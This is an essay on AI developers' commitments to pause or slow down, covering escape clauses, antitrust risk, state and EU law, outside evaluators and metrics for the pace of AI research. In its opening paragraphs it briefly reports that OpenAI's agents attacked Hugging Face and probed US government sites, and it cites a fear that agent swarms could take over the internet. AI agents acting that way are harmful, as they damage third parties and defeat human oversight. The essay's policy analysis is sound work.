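In July, after the disclosure that its agents had carried out a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, it reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

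OpenAI had also slowed development of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown. An if-then commitment therefore seems to have had some effect, even though no rival had promised to do the same.

Anthropic did not match the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but its response shows that one company's pause does little to oblige a competitor to pause too.

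On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and hours later it halted training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. This pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

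OpenAI bore these costs without a promise from anyone else. It also held off on going public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evidently, a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks even if its competitors don't.

A pause of six months or more would be a much harder test. In the earlier example of two companies, each got 1 if both proceeded, and a company that waited alone got 0. If the loss is proportional to time, a company that waits alone loses about 0.04 over two weeks of a year and 0.5 over six months. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models. The French site Le Recul reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September pause.

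OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had attacked another company and alarmed several government agencies, and another incident could have been very expensive. A developer has less reason to pause alone when the danger falls mainly on the public, or when a rival is about to create the same danger anyway. The pauses are therefore compatible with making promises of long delays conditional on rivals' conduct, but they make it harder to justify that escape clause in a promise to stop for two weeks after an accident.

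### Who could enforce a published policy

The Court can hold states to their declarations, but a developer's published policy is usually not a contract with its rivals, because they have given nothing in exchange for it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, but a rival would struggle to show this when the developer has reserved the right to change the policy, as in all twelve policies in METR's comparison. Customers, investors or consumer protection agencies might have a claim if a company lied about its safeguards, but that claim would not cover a company that openly changed its mind.

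Unlike states, companies are subject to legislatures that can bind them without their consent. This weakens one of the best defences of self-judging reservations, which is that states would promise nothing without them. If a developer refuses to make a firm commitment, a government can impose one. Three legal regimes have partly done this by holding developers accountable for policies they write themselves.

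California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A rival that has waited because it relied on another company's framework cannot sue under the law.

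A company can escape a commitment by amending its framework before it acts. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain topics, such as thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this rule would let a company change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. By contrast, even Portugal had to notify the UN Secretary-General before a change to its declaration took effect. The attorney general might reply that a company must follow its published version until it publishes another.

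A developer that uses an escape clause already in its framework is complying with the framework. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that it had rigorously confirmed a rival's carelessness when it had only read a rumour, the attorney general could challenge the statement, and a court would have to decide whether it was honest and reasonable. This is close to the International Court of Justice's good-faith review in Djibouti's case against France. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations, and they may know what the company believed.

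New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties to publish a framework, comply with it and explain material changes. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act has the same weakness, because the company still chooses the standard it must follow.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. They must implement their safety frameworks, record how and why they change them, and give the European Commission's AI Office each new version within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

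Amending the policy is a less reliable way to escape a commitment in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company could follow its weakened framework and still break the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would first have to decide that the weaker safeguards were inadequate, which may be difficult when the technical evidence is uncertain.

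OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian and European rules, and expects to update it as its processes and the regulations change. A regulator's power to enforce the Preparedness Framework, including its adjustment clause, may therefore depend on how much of it the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates.

The sponsors of the state laws evidently do not think these laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes and three colleagues from New York, Illinois and California called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wanted the companies to negotiate it and third parties to verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. However, federal competition law may prohibit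 such an agreement, and the legislators' statement does not protect companies that sign one.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

A firm promise between competing companies can be illegal, whereas no law penalises a state for accepting the Court's jurisdiction on firm terms.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that the companies cannot defend them as reasonable. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, such as three car makers agreeing to build fewer cars, which would probably raise prices.

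Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. The risk depends on how they arrange the pause. The table applies his analysis to three versions of a scheme in which failing a safety test triggers a pause.

| Arrangement | What rivals can rely on | Risk under the Sherman Act |
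|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Very little | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | The auditor's decisions | Intermediate, because one company's failed test restricts another's output |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | The terms of the agreement | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

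The arrangements that rivals could rely on most also carry the most legal risk. To make a pause credible, companies need to commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who defects. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use these steps to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Competition law gives developers a reason to keep their promises self-judging. Anthropic's policy looks like an independent business decision if Anthropic alone decides whether its rivals have been careful enough, but developers' policies begin to look like a single agreement when an outside body decides for all of them. A self-judging clause doesn't guarantee protection under competition law, though. Car makers that agree to build fewer cars have still made an agreement, even if each can leave whenever it likes.

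A reciprocal promise falls between an independent decision and an agreement. Companies may generally watch their rivals and respond, and in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement. But in Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), it inferred an agreement among film distributors who had each received the same proposal, knew that the others had received it, and then acted on it. One company's statement that it will pause if its rivals do is not an agreement, but it looks more like one if the rivals reply that they will too and then pause.

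OpenAI's Charter raises the same problem. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with another project, but would presumably need that project's consent to start assisting it. Once the two companies had worked out the details, they might have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

### Whether a court would accept safety as a defence

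If a court applied the rule of reason to a pause, the companies would still have to show that it helped competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

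Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. Developers could also find some support in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The Supreme Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to a college television plan because sports teams cannot offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the plan down. Developers could argue that customers will not buy AI they cannot trust and that common safety rules make trust possible. This seems a better argument for shared tests than for stopping development.

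Even a good defence might take years to establish. A company that lost could owe three times the damages it had caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. In Felstead's view, these risks are enough to discourage companies from making agreements that might turn out to be lawful.

Competing companies that agree to slow down may be sued by their customers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging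 companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that leaders of the other three publicly agreed the same day.

This looks like thin evidence of an agreement, because executives can agree that AI should slow down without agreeing on who will stop what, or when. A more definite promise to pause would give the plaintiffs a stronger case. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

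European competition law raises similar difficulties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and mentions those that limit or control "technical development". The article allows exceptions for agreements that improve production or promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but companies would have to show that a pause qualified.

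### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Both can be right, because each company can take some steps alone. For example, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In a later policy statement, OpenAI also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Neither commitment shows that the companies could lawfully agree to stop training.

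Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that companies would use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that wants everyone to slow down might prefer a law and also seek an exemption so that companies can make an agreement if Congress does not pass a law.

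The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition and that the engineers' case arguably prohibited them from doing so. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not report how many experts it asked, so the responses are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

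Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion. Guidance on when a court or agency should apply the rule of reason to a pause would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption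 as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which would give them an official opinion on a specific draft commitment, including its escape clause. This is slower than relying on general guidance, and a favourable letter would not stop customers or states from suing.

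Congress could go further by requiring every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its rivals. A more modest option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason but excludes agreements that restrict output. In his March article, Felstead suggests allowing restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Developers would then gain legal protection by letting someone else check their decisions, which would reverse the present incentive.

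## Offers to slow down if rivals do, and who would check

Between June and September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all publicly endorsed some kind of coordinated slowdown, despite the risk of a cartel case. To turn these endorsements into a reciprocal commitment, the companies would have to agree on what triggers the slowdown, what ends it, whose compliance counts and who decides.

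### The offers of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the company's Anthropic Institute, uses this term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

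Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point, but its data suggest AI is getting gradually closer. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the results show that Claude is improving but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

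This makes recursive self-improvement an awkward trigger. If developers wait until AI can build its successor unaided, they will probably slow down too late. Any earlier trigger is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold and measure whether a company has reached it.

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so they did not need to specify what would trigger a slowdown. By one estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, they included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

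The signatories wanted different things. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI added, without giving a figure, that AI development might one day accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

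Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time to slow down had already come. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

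1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other parties. Under Amodei's plan, developers would continue training but take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. The slowdown could therefore end, and outsiders would help decide when, but someone would still have to define "adequate".

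Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details "need working through". Apart from Altman's promise on evaluators, the replies contained almost nothing that rivals could hold the companies to.

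David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would prove they only wanted regulation that favoured them. But a refusal would prove very little, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not slow down alone even if its offer to slow down with rivals were sincere. The dare is a better test of whether a company will take the first step, which it can do without its rivals.

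A more serious objection is that a uniform slowdown favours the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leader is six months ahead and every company drops to half speed, the nearest rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. This doesn't make the offer insincere, but it gives rivals a reason to want different terms.

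In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He was offering to slow AI development rather than stop or pause it, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The table sets out the terms of the main proposals.

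| Proposal | What triggers the slowdown | What ends it | Whose compliance counts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call, June | AI nearing the ability to build its successor | Left to the future mechanism | Developers worldwide | Left to the future mechanism |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | None yet; tools come first | None yet | Companies and countries at the frontier | Left to an international effort with US support |
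| Amodei's second step, September | Already met, in his view | Adequate time for safeguards, or the loss of the lead over China | Frontier developers in democracies | Companies and governments set limits; evaluators confirm that companies took enough time |
| Amodei's third step, September | An agreement between governments | Left to the agreement | Democratic and authoritarian states | Governments |

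### The condition that China take part

Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them.

This limit applies to the total delay, whether developers stop or only slow down. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, they use up their lead in nine months. If they continue at half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts eighteen. Either way, they delay dangerous models by nine months in total. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. On these assumptions, American companies can gain that much without China's cooperation only if their lead is at least that long. They could gain more if Chinese developers depend on copying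 American advances, because a slowdown in the United States would then slow China too.

In effect, Amodei attached a release clause to a promise to slow down. The American companies would match one another's slowdowns until their lead over China was nearly gone. Someone would have to estimate that lead, though Chinese developers may keep their most advanced work secret. If each company makes its own estimate, the clause is self-judging, and a company eager to speed up again can choose a low estimate.

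The limit would matter less if China joined. Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this with Cold War limits on missiles.

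The comparison helps explain why two rivals might both accept a limit, but missiles are easier to count than research advances. Amodei acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either country how fast the other was developing AI.

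### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a more definite procedure in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
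5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's model fails a biological weapons test on 1 March. A stops work on the model and notifies companies B and C, which stop similar work even though their own models have not failed. By June, A and B have safeguards that meet the threshold, so they resume. C's safeguards do not meet it, so C has to wait until its own safeguards do.

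Who decides depends on which of four versions the developers use:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the scheme.
- **A collective agreement.** Developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause.
- **A common auditor.** One auditor tests the models of several developers, which have agreed to pause if any of the models fails.
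- **A legal requirement.** The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Under the voluntary version, the company that would have to slow down makes every finding itself. A common auditor would remove most of that discretion, but competition law may prevent companies from using one, just as it may prevent a direct agreement. A legal requirement avoids that problem if a legislature is willing to pass one.

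No group of frontier developers has adopted the whole scheme. OpenAI's August pause resembled the second step, but Anthropic did not take the third step, which was to stop too.

That third step is the most demanding. If four developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing a test in a given year, each would pause because of its own failures about once a decade. Under the scheme, the chance that all four have to pause in a given year is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). Each company therefore has a reason to argue for easier tests or a narrower reading of which work is "related".

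The scheme could also miss dangers that the tests don't cover and companies that haven't joined. Because it responds to dangerous capabilities in particular models, it would not limit the speed of AI research itself unless the tests also covered a model's ability to automate that research.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working at company A could tell company B whether A was complying without revealing A's secrets. Amodei's evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to draw them from several organisations and give them access comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk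 assessment teams have.

Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas a company that voluntarily admits an evaluator can also end the arrangement. An evaluator could tell a rival that a company had broken its promise, but that alone would not stop the company.

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what such evaluators can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.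 METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it might be able to apply one standard to several rivals.

METR has been willing to criticize its host, Anthropic. In a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

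The main difficulty is how much an evaluator may disclose. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely published their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but in a reciprocal agreement those developers are the ones that need to be convinced, and they would have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing the reasons for it. METR made that trust somewhat easier by keeping the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

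Evaluators can also miss things. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 Anthropic employees in July, or more than 2,000 for each full-time evaluator. A team that small depends heavily on the company to show it where to look and could easily miss a project the company wanted to hide.

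### Measuring the speed of progress

A promise to slow down also requires a way to measure speed. On 17 September, Anthropic published three measures and proposed that other developers adopt them: how much AI research AI carries out, how well humans oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research by the first measure. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

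The share of research led by AI is only an indirect measure of speed. A company could automate half of its research and go no faster if the other half remained a bottleneck. Measuring the share also requires deciding who "led" a piece of work, which companies could do differently.

METR tried to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. By this measure, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models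 are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

These differences matter because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the normal rate of progress as one sign of the "highly capable" models that its Appendix A covers. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the report the company put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. No available measurement can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whoever chooses the method largely decides whether Anthropic has reached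 the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is probably too slow for a threshold meant to trigger a slowdown.

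ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's appeal to slow down. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't show that it broke a promise. Most of the acceleration METR measured came before the September essay, and Amodei had offered to slow down only alongside others. An index of this kind also needs several new models to show a change of speed, so if Anthropic had slowed down in mid-September, METR might not have been able to tell by the end of October.

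### Monitoring computing power

Developers could also check one another's use of computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips and data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity, so an inspector could count the chips, compare their power use with the company's reports, and examine logs of the jobs they ran. Anthropic now publishes how it divides its computing power and plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor the figures, but until they do, rivals must rely on the company's own account.

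How much a limit on computing power would achieve depends on why AI progress has sped up. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He estimated that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

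Tadepalli illustrates his argument with a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research:

speed of progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 46 percent faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). If the company also doubles its computing power, progress becomes twice as fast. One can argue that AI caused the whole increase, since the company bought the extra computing power to make use of AI's work. For an agreement to slow down, though, the cause matters less than whether companies can limit and inspect an input. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis supports restricting the computing power used for research.

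In the same model, a limit that halved a company's research computing power would slow its research by about 27 percent (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). But if AI made its researchers about 1.8 times as productive, the company would return to its original speed without breaking the limit. The developers would have to keep tightening the limit as their models improved.

Companies could also get around the limit by misreporting what their chips were doing. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce large amounts of text, which can look much like answering customers' questions. An inspector who saw only electricity use might not notice the difference. Evaluators with access to the company's records would have a better chance, so the two methods work best together. Neither method would find research on undisclosed computers.

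### The disclosures of December 2026

In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on how fast their models were improving. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) and AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) both report that the companies disagree on how to measure this speed and when to slow down.

Either disagreement could make a reciprocal promise hard to apply. Suppose company A promises to slow down when AI leads half of its research, and company B promises to do so when its models improve at three times the old rate. A reaches 45 percent and B reaches 2.8 times. Both are close to their limits, but neither has to slow down, and neither can tell from the other's figure which company is going faster. If A then reaches 50 percent, it has to slow down while B continues. A could reasonably complain that B had chosen an easier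 limit, and B could reply that A was further along.

A common unit would remove some of this confusion, but the companies could still honestly disagree about the threshold. A company that trusts its safeguards can reasonably accept a higher speed than one that doubts its own. A company also has a commercial reason to set its threshold just above its current speed, and its rivals cannot easily tell which reason led to its choice.

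Amodei's terms may also have changed. Digital Journal, which carried the AFP report, also ran the headline "Anthropic boss backs global AI pause if China included". A month earlier, he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. China's participation might make a pause feasible, but it's harder to see how it would make one desirable.

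## Drafting an escape clause that leaves the commitment standing

An escape clause weakens a promise less if it limits when a company may use it, what the company may do under it and how long the exception lasts. AI developers' policies contain few such limits. Diplomats have written many into agreements on warships, missiles and tariffs, and developers could copy several.

### Models from arms control and trade

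The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so Article 21 let a party exceed its limits if new ships built by a country not bound by them had, "in the opinion of that Party", materially affected its national security.

This was a self-judging release clause, but the party invoking it had to specify the increase it wanted and give its reasons, and the other two could respond only with a "proportionate increase" in the same categories of ship. If a party had used the clause to exceed its destroyer limit, the submarine limits would have stayed in place.

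Britain, the United States and France used a similar clause in a second naval treaty, from 1936, when Japan, which had stayed out of the treaty, refused to deny that it was building battleships above the limit of 35,000 tons. They invoked the clause in 1938 and after three months agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They had to rely on Japan's silence because they could not inspect its shipyards. The new Japanese battleships would displace about 64,000 tons. War broke out the following year, so nobody learned how long the higher limit would have held.

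Most later arms-control treaties let a party withdraw completely but not partially. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to state those events and give six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Russia had no forum in which to contest the decision, but the notice period gave it six months to prepare.

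Trade law offers a more detailed model. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a country may temporarily restrict imports if a surge of them seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to. Its authorities must first investigate and publish a report. The restriction may go only as far as necessary and normally lasts no more than four years. The country must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries. If they can't agree, the exporting countries may withdraw equivalent concessions, though sometimes only after three years. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, the country may impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days, but must refund it if the investigation finds no injury.

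The main weakness of this system is that it is slow. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO's appellate body ruled against them in November 2003, and the United States lifted them the next month. By then, the tariffs had protected American steel makers for about 20 months. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would double five times in that period.

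### Triggers and evidence

The clause below is a new proposal that no developer has adopted, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that a company has promised three safeguards for any model whose ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons exceeds a stated threshold. The company will filter out dangerous answers, check the identity of users who ask detailed questions about either subject, and protect the model's weights against theft.

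> *Triggers.* The company may lower a safeguard only if (a) another developer has released a model above the same threshold, and that model answers at least 60 of the 100 dangerous requests in the agreed test for the subject; (b) the weights of such a model have become public; or (c) a government has ordered the company in writing to lower the safeguard.

A closed list avoids the problem with the Connally reservation, which covered any matter the United States determined to be domestic. But the drafters will fail to foresee something. This list, for example, omits the case where a rival builds a dangerous model and uses it only internally. The company could add that trigger later, but only by amending the clause in public.

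Choosing what to measure is hard. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

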